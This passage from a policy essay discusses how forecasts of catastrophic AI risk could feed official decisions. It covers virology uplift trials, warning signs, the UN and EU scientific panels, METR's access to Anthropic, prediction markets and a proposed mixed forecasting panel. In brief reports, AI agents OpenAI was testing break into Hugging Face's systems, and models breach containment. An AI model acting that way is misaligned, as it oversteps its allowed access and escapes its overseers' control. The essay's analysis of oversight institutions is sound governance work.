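Most of the experts surveyed expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

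In a later experiment, forecasters instead overestimated how much AI would help. The non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks related to making a virus. Some had only the internet, while others also had the language models of summer 2025. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report the median forecast of 77 superforecasters and experts, which was that 12% of novices without AI and 27% of those with it would complete all three main tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% (roughly five people) and 5.2% (roughly four).

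With so few successes, the trial could not rule out a moderate benefit from AI, and the models tested are now out of date. The forecasters still treated the result as reassuring, lowering their median estimate from 0.3% to 0.2% for the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or costs $1 trillion. Experts had underestimated how well AI would do on a virology test and then overestimated how much it would help beginners in a laboratory.

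### Warning signs that trigger action

Forecasts can be wrong by years, so people can agree in advance to act when they observe a particular sign. Cremer and Whittlestone call such signs canaries, after the birds that warned coal miners of bad air. In their method, experts list milestones on the way to a feared event and draw arrows from each milestone to those it would make possible. A milestone with many outgoing arrows is a good canary, and so is one that cannot be bypassed.

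Cremer and Whittlestone illustrate this with election manipulation. They suggest asking people who run online political campaigns what limits their influence. If voters stop replying once they recognise a bot, progress in conversational AI is a warning sign. That was reasonable in 2021, but chatbots have since become fluent, so a list of warning signs needs regular revision.

A warning sign only helps if people know what to do when it appears. A good agreement specifies the test, the result that triggers action, the action and the person responsible. Writing this down early matters because, once the sign appears, those who would lose out from the action have a reason to dispute what the sign means.

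A warning sign can be useful even if most of its alarms are false. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a danger is close, and a sign appears in 80% of cases when it is close and 10% when it is not. Seeing the sign raises the chance to about 30%, so about seven in ten alarms are false. A precaution that costs $100 million is still worth taking if it would prevent more than about $340 million of harm when the danger is close. Cremer and Whittlestone likewise prefer some wasted monitoring to a missed warning.

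The warning sign must also appear early enough for people to act on it. If a screening law takes two years to pass and come into force, a sign that appears six months before the danger is too late. Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge that some milestones could lead to very rapid progress, and that publishing a map of them might help developers reach them sooner.

AI companies and regulators more often discuss thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of ability that triggers safeguards, such as matching top virologists on a test. A risk threshold is a limit on the estimated harm, such as a 1% yearly chance of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people. Risk thresholds are closer to what people care about, but when estimates differ tenfold, a company can choose an estimate that keeps it under the limit. Capability thresholds are easier to check, but they can be weakly related to harm, as the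 laboratory trial suggested. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) warned that variable data and the importance of hands-on skill make AI's contribution in biology especially hard to measure.

Established risk management frameworks require an organisation to set criteria before analysing a risk and then compare the results with those criteria. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that safety practices for the most advanced AI often fit poorly with these frameworks.

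Forecasts can connect a limit on risk with something people can test. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine repeating the laboratory trial with newer models. The median chance of a large outbreak in 2028 was 0.3% if 5% of novices succeeded, 0.7% if 25% of those with AI did, and 1.3% if 50% did. A straight line between the last two figures reaches 1% at a success rate of about 38%. A government that wanted to keep the risk below 1% could therefore repeat the trial every year and prepare to act well before the rate reached 38%.

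The forecasters expected success rates of 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030, so they would not expect this alarm to be triggered soon. But experts also expected the virology threshold to be years away, which is a good reason to run the trial rather than rely on the forecast.

### Why finding a danger does not remove it

In software security, machines can find dangers faster than people can deal with them. Anthropic runs a programme in which AI searches widely used software for flaws that attackers could exploit, but users are not protected from a flaw until someone repairs it.

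Fixing a reported software flaw takes people many steps. The maintainer has to confirm that the flaw is real, decide how urgent it is, and write or approve a change that does not break anything else. Every organisation that uses the software then has to test and install the new version. Many maintainers are volunteers, and hospitals or power companies cannot restart their systems whenever an update appears.

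The slowest step limits the speed of the whole process. If AI reports 1,000 software flaws a month and maintainers can fix 200, the backlog grows by 800 a month. Doubling the number of reports would not get more flaws fixed, and it might delay urgent repairs if maintainers had to read more reports to find them. If maintainers could fix 400 flaws a month, users who installed the updates would be protected from 200 more flaws each month.

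AI can help with this work by checking reports, removing duplicates, drafting changes and running tests, but someone still has to take responsibility for a change to software that millions of people use. It may therefore be better to spend the next dollar on maintainers than on searching for more flaws. It may also be better to rank flaws by the expected harm each repair would prevent. Attackers never exploit most flaws, so fixing the most dangerous ones first could remove much of the risk.

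## What institutions could do this work?

No existing institution covers the whole path from a question about AI risk to an official response. Scientific panels advise governments but mostly describe the evidence in words. Forecasting organisations publish probabilities, some of them from AI systems, but no government has to respond to them. Outside evaluators have begun to see AI companies' private data but cannot publish much of it. A better system could largely be built by joining existing parts.

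We can compare the designs by asking who sets the questions, who sees the evidence, who makes the estimates, who checks them and who must respond.

### Scientific panels

The *International AI Safety Report* gives governments a summary of research on advanced AI. The 30 countries that the UK invited to its 2023 AI Safety Summit can each nominate an adviser, as can the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union. These advisers comment on the content and promote the findings at home, but no government has to act on them.

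The UN has a separate Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and, in February 2026, appointed its 40 members to three-year terms from more than 2,600 applicants. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the panel must write a yearly report on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts outside the military domain. It cannot set rules or prescribe policies, and its findings do not need the UN's approval. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* calls this kind of arrangement fragile, because governments want assessments that fit political realities while scientists need freedom from political influence.

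The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first findings in July 2026. Its *Preliminary Report* describes a dilemma for governments, which need scientific evidence to act but may find it is too late by the time the evidence is clear. This is a good reason to add forecasts, which give officials something to act on before the evidence is complete.

The panel can also react between yearly reports. In summer 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About two months later, the panel released a brief on the incident, summarised in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). In the brief, the panel concluded that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together in a real system,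 but it did not predict severe loss of control. A forecast of how often such incidents would happen over the next year would have been useful, and people could have checked it soon afterwards.

Governments discuss the panel's work at a yearly Global Dialogue. The next one is in New York on 3–4 May 2027, and its co-chairs must seek agreement on priorities for a UN review that September, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The review comes 14 months after the panel's first report. Governments do not have to explain why they reject a finding.

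The EU's scientific panel, whose experts took office in June 2026, works with a regulator that has legal powers. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the panel contributed questions to formal requests the Commission's AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. The office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, including whether the EU was affected and what the companies had changed. The panel can also alert the office to systemic risks. Under the AI Act, an alert allows the Commission to investigate but does not oblige it to.

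On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to demand access to the most advanced models, but its evaluation unit had only 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the AI Office has also reviewed recent capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research for another advisory body. EU advisers therefore already receive much of the information needed for regular forecasts.

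An international body with a monitoring role is still a proposal. Finland and Norway put it forward and 20 other countries signed it, as Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. The EU supports the idea, but the United States opposes international regulation of AI.

Neither the UN's description of its panel nor the Commission's account of the November meeting mentions AI forecasts. The Automated AI Risk Outlook, run by a research institute, is the clearest working example of regular AI forecasts of catastrophe.

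### What an outside evaluator can see and publish

A panel that relies on published research will miss evidence that only AI companies have. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people. Evaluators therefore examine the evidence and publish their conclusions. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's.

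The first major result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR saw data on training, computing power and unreleased models, read Anthropic's forecasts for a future model and interviewed staff. It estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Most of the acceleration probably came from AI doing AI research.

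Private evidence can change such estimates. Mowshowitz reports that adding recent unreleased models raised one estimate of the speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. The change is modest, but someone who looked only at public models could have argued that, apart from one jump, progress had not sped up at all.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose the redactions and list the important kinds of evidence it could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain which was right. More independent judges would be especially useful for interpreting this evidence, but outsiders cannot see it.

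Readers have to decide how far to trust the evaluator. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that AI research has sped up dramatically, and the evaluator then reports that it has. If the evaluator would report a dramatic speed-up in 90% of cases when it is real and 20% when it is not, the reader's estimate should rise to about 66%. With a false-alarm rate of 50% instead of 20%, it should rise only to about 44%. A hundred forecasters who all rely on the same evaluator would also share its mistakes.

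METR's record gives some reason to trust it, because it has disagreed with Anthropic even when the company gave it access. In May 2026, METR (2026) publicly stated that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a survey of how people used the model had too small a sample and poorly designed questions. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

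Some of the secrecy problem has practical remedies. Several evaluators could examine the same private data and record separate estimates before comparing them. Anthropic already works with two others, SecureBio and Accenture, though their work may cover different risks. A regulator or legislature could also read the unredacted version, which would let officials check the reasoning without revealing it to competitors. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for the US Congress to obtain that version by subpoena. If access is a legal right, as in the EU, a company cannot withdraw it after an unwelcome report.

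### Government forecasting programmes and prediction markets

IARPA's tournaments were research projects with end dates, but governments have also run longer-lasting forecasting programmes for their own staff. US intelligence agencies had an internal prediction market on classified networks from 2010 to 2020, and the UK government launched a forecasting platform called Cosmic Bazaar in 2020. A government that runs its own programme can ask about decisions it faces and let people with security clearance use secret information. Adding AI forecasters would be fairly easy for questions that rely on public evidence, but using them with secret evidence would require running the models on secure computers.

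Zhang and colleagues report that monthly trading on public prediction markets has grown to tens of billions of dollars and that Kalshi, one of the main exchanges, operates under US financial regulation. Anyone with relevant information can profit by trading on it, without persuading a committee. In one experiment that Yang and Sandberg cite, a market predicted disease rates more accurately than extrapolating from past trends did. But they also list three obstacles: gambling laws, too few traders and people's reluctance to wait for their money.

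Waiting is a particular problem for bets on catastrophe. Suppose a market's price implies a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050, and a trader is sure the right figure is 2%. The trader can pay $0.95 for a contract that returns $1 if there is no catastrophe. The expected profit is 3 cents, or about 3% over 24 years, while a bond paying 4% a year would grow by about 156%, so almost nobody would tie up money to correct the price. Traders who expect a catastrophe may not be alive to collect their winnings.

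The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a form of government called futarchy, which uses markets to choose policies. People vote on a measure of how well the country is doing, and traders bet on what that measure will be with and without a proposed policy. If the price is higher with the policy, the government adopts it. The exchange then cancels trades that assumed the other choice and returns the money. Some organisations that manage cryptocurrency projects have already made decisions this way.

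Under futarchy, it is clear who must respond to a forecast, since the government agrees in advance to follow the market price. That commitment also makes mistakes more dangerous. A price can reflect the circumstances in which a policy passes as well as the policy's effects, as the forecasts about an AI pause did. Long-dated contracts would also have the waiting problem. For AI risk, it would be safer to use such markets as advice.

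### The Save 2050 proposal

Save 2050, the most ambitious design, is a proposal by Zhang and colleagues to let any person, organisation or AI system register a prediction with its date, conditions, probability and evidence. AI tools would make vague predictions precise, and large simulations would combine them into several possible futures. Users could then ask for the most likely future or explore one based on their own assumptions. The system would regularly close settled predictions, remove outdated ones and save a dated copy of its forecasts.

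Forecasters would earn money or reputation for accurate predictions, and a smaller reward for work that helped someone else make one. Predictions for 2050 would receive interim scores based partly on early indicators and partly on other forecasters' later predictions. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that interim prices could reflect noise and sentiment for years because no event would correct them. Comparing predictions with one another is meant to help, but like reciprocal scoring, it cannot detect errors the forecasters share.

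The simulations would be hard to trust. Zhang and colleagues consider a faulty simulator far more dangerous than a single bad forecast, because it could turn many good inputs into a wrong forecast with high stated confidence. They want competing simulators, each with its own record of accuracy. They also think that no company or government should own the system, and that participants should be free to copy its data and rules and start a rival version. This would protect against a dishonest operator, but it would leave officials with several competing forecasts and no duty to respond to any of them.

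Save 2050 exists only as a paper published in August 2026. Its first phase, lasting up to five years, would build prototypes in one or two subjects. A system combining subjects would follow 5–15 years from now, and worldwide participation would come later. This schedule is too slow to address AI risks before 2030, but governments could adopt the registry and the dated copies of forecasts now.

### Tools for reasoning and coordination

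AI could also help people reason and cooperate without producing an official forecast. Forethought, a research organisation, has proposed tools that trace claims to their sources, add context to misleading statements and track how reliable public figures have been. It also argues for tools that help groups negotiate and check that others keep their promises. The Future of Life Foundation, which helps start organisations working on safe AI development, ran a fellowship in 2025 for people building tools for human reasoning.

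These tools could support any of the institutions above. For example, a panel could trace ten news reports to one unreliable source before giving them to its forecasters. Tools for checking agreements might matter more, because two companies that both want to slow down may each refuse unless they can confirm that the other has. But these tools do not give anyone the authority to demand evidence or require a response.

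### How the designs compare

| Design | Who sets the questions? | Who sees the evidence? | Who estimates? | Who checks? | Who must respond? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report* | Chair, with national advisers | Mostly the public | Experts, mainly in words | Advisers and other scientists | Nobody |
| UN panel | Panel, within its mandate | Mostly the public | 40 experts, mainly in words | Other scientists | Nobody, but governments discuss it |
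| EU panel | Panel and AI Office | AI Office can demand company data | Panel's experts | AI Office | Nobody, but the Commission may act |
| METR at Anthropic | METR, with Anthropic's agreement | METR, while readers see part | METR's staff | Few people outside the two organisations | Nobody |
| Government programme | Officials | Participants, sometimes including secrets | Mostly officials | Events | Nobody |
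| Prediction market | Exchange | Each trader sees different evidence | Traders, with or without AI | Events | Nobody |
| Futarchy | Voters set the goal | Each trader sees different evidence | Traders, with or without AI | Events | Government |
| Save 2050 | Anyone | Anyone | People and AI | Events and interim scores | Nobody |

The last column shows the most common gap. The EU panel would be the easiest existing body to extend because it already advises a regulator that can demand evidence.

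### One year of a mixed panel

Suppose the EU gave its scientific panel a small forecasting team. The numbers below are invented, but several of the steps already happen somewhere.

In January, the panel and the AI Office choose the questions. One is how likely an AI-enabled cyberattack is to cause more than $10 billion of damage in Europe the following year. Legislators, perhaps after consulting a citizens' assembly, set a 2% limit on that probability. The panel and the AI Office already discuss topics together, and Good Judgment collects its forecasting questions from decision-makers. The numerical limit is only a proposal.

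In February and March, the AI Office asks companies about incidents and unreleased models, and an outside evaluator examines the most sensitive data. Both kinds of access now exist, although only a few companies have given evaluators access this deep. Passing a summary of this evidence to a forecasting group every year would be new.

In April, 30 experts and superforecasters privately record estimates with a median of 2%. AI forecasters from several companies separately answer the same question, and their median is 5%. The Forecasting Research Institute already collects both kinds of forecast for research, but using them together as official advice is still a proposal.

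In May, staff compare the reasons and find that two AI models counted damage worldwide. They reword the question and rerun the models, and the AI median falls to 3%. The experts then read the AI forecasters' evidence, learn of several incidents they had missed, and also move to 3%. Researchers have found and corrected similar misreadings in risk models, so this step is practical today.

The June task is to estimate the effect of requiring large companies to install urgent security updates within a week. The group thinks this would lower the risk from 3% to 1.8%, saving at least $120 million a year (0.012 × $10 billion). The measure is worth adopting if it costs $50 million. People and AI systems can make such forecasts now, but the AI systems often misjudge the size of an effect, so the panel should also calculate the result for a much smaller effect.

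In July, the panel publishes its forecasts, the reasons for them and any disagreements. Existing panels also publish yearly reports, but without this kind of scored record of human and AI forecasts.

The Commission then has until October to adopt the measure or explain why it will not. No such duty applies to the AI panels described here, but climate policy has a precedent. The UK's Climate Change Act of 2008 requires the government to respond in Parliament to yearly progress reports from an independent committee.

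In December, staff score the forecasts on questions that have resolved, such as how many serious incidents companies reported that year. Forecasting tournaments already score forecasts this way. Staff then use the scores to adjust how much weight each person and model gets on similar questions. If a warning sign appears during the year, the panel can send an alert without waiting for the next report.

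### Cost, capture and false precision

Machine forecasts would be a small part of the cost. Zhang and colleagues put a high-quality AI forecast at about $1. At that price, running four models on 500 questions every week would cost about $104,000 a year, or $832,000 at the $8 per answer that FutureSearch's system cost. Thirty experts working 20 days each at $1,000 a day would cost $600,000. Even with staff, the total could be a few million dollars, which is small compared with the cost of the security programmes that these forecasts might help governments choose.

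Specialists' time is harder to replace. The AI Office's 36 evaluators cannot test models, investigate incidents and estimate hundreds of probabilities at once. AI forecasters could answer most of the routine questions, leaving specialists to work on those where models' forecasts differ or private evidence matters. This would save time only if staff did not have to check every answer in detail.

Capture by industry is a more serious concern, because many people who understand advanced AI have worked for the companies that build it. UN panel members must disclose conflicts of interest, but Tech Policy Press argues that the public needs an itemised list for each member. It stresses that the lack of such lists is not evidence of capture. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposes allowing at most three experts with industry ties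 in each working group.

A limit like this reduces the influence of biased members but does not remove it. Suppose nine independent experts and three industry experts each estimate a risk, and the three industry estimates are the lowest. Including them lowers the group's median from the fifth-lowest independent estimate to halfway between the third- and fourth-lowest. Publishing the median with and without the industry experts would show whether they changed it.

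Evaluators have conflicts of interest too. Anthropic says they should not hold shares in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. AI companies give METR access to their models and let it use them for free, and METR also gives technical help to the European AI Office. A regulator would get a better check by using several evaluators with different funding, though these ties do not show that METR is biased. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop the AI Office held on the independence and qualifications evaluators need.

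Critics could also object that a figure such as 3% makes a guess look like a measurement. Words are imprecise too, since one reader may take "low risk" to mean 0.1% and another 5%. But a single number is misleading when the panel is split. If 30 members say 1% and ten say 20%, the median is 1% and the mean is 5.75%, but neither figure shows that a quarter of the panel is very worried. Tech Policy Press makes a similar complaint about the UN panel's first report, which presented a broad consensus and noted only that "no member endorses every point". A mixed panel could publish every estimate anonymously, with the AI forecasts shown separately.

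Officials may still ignore the result. Asking about an upcoming decision, such as one a minister must make in October, produces a forecast that is harder to ignore than one about the distant future. Requiring officials to respond also helps, but the response can be vague, as OpenAI's answer to the public's recommendations was in 2023. A useful rule would require the official to name a decision, give the reasons and set a date for carrying it out.
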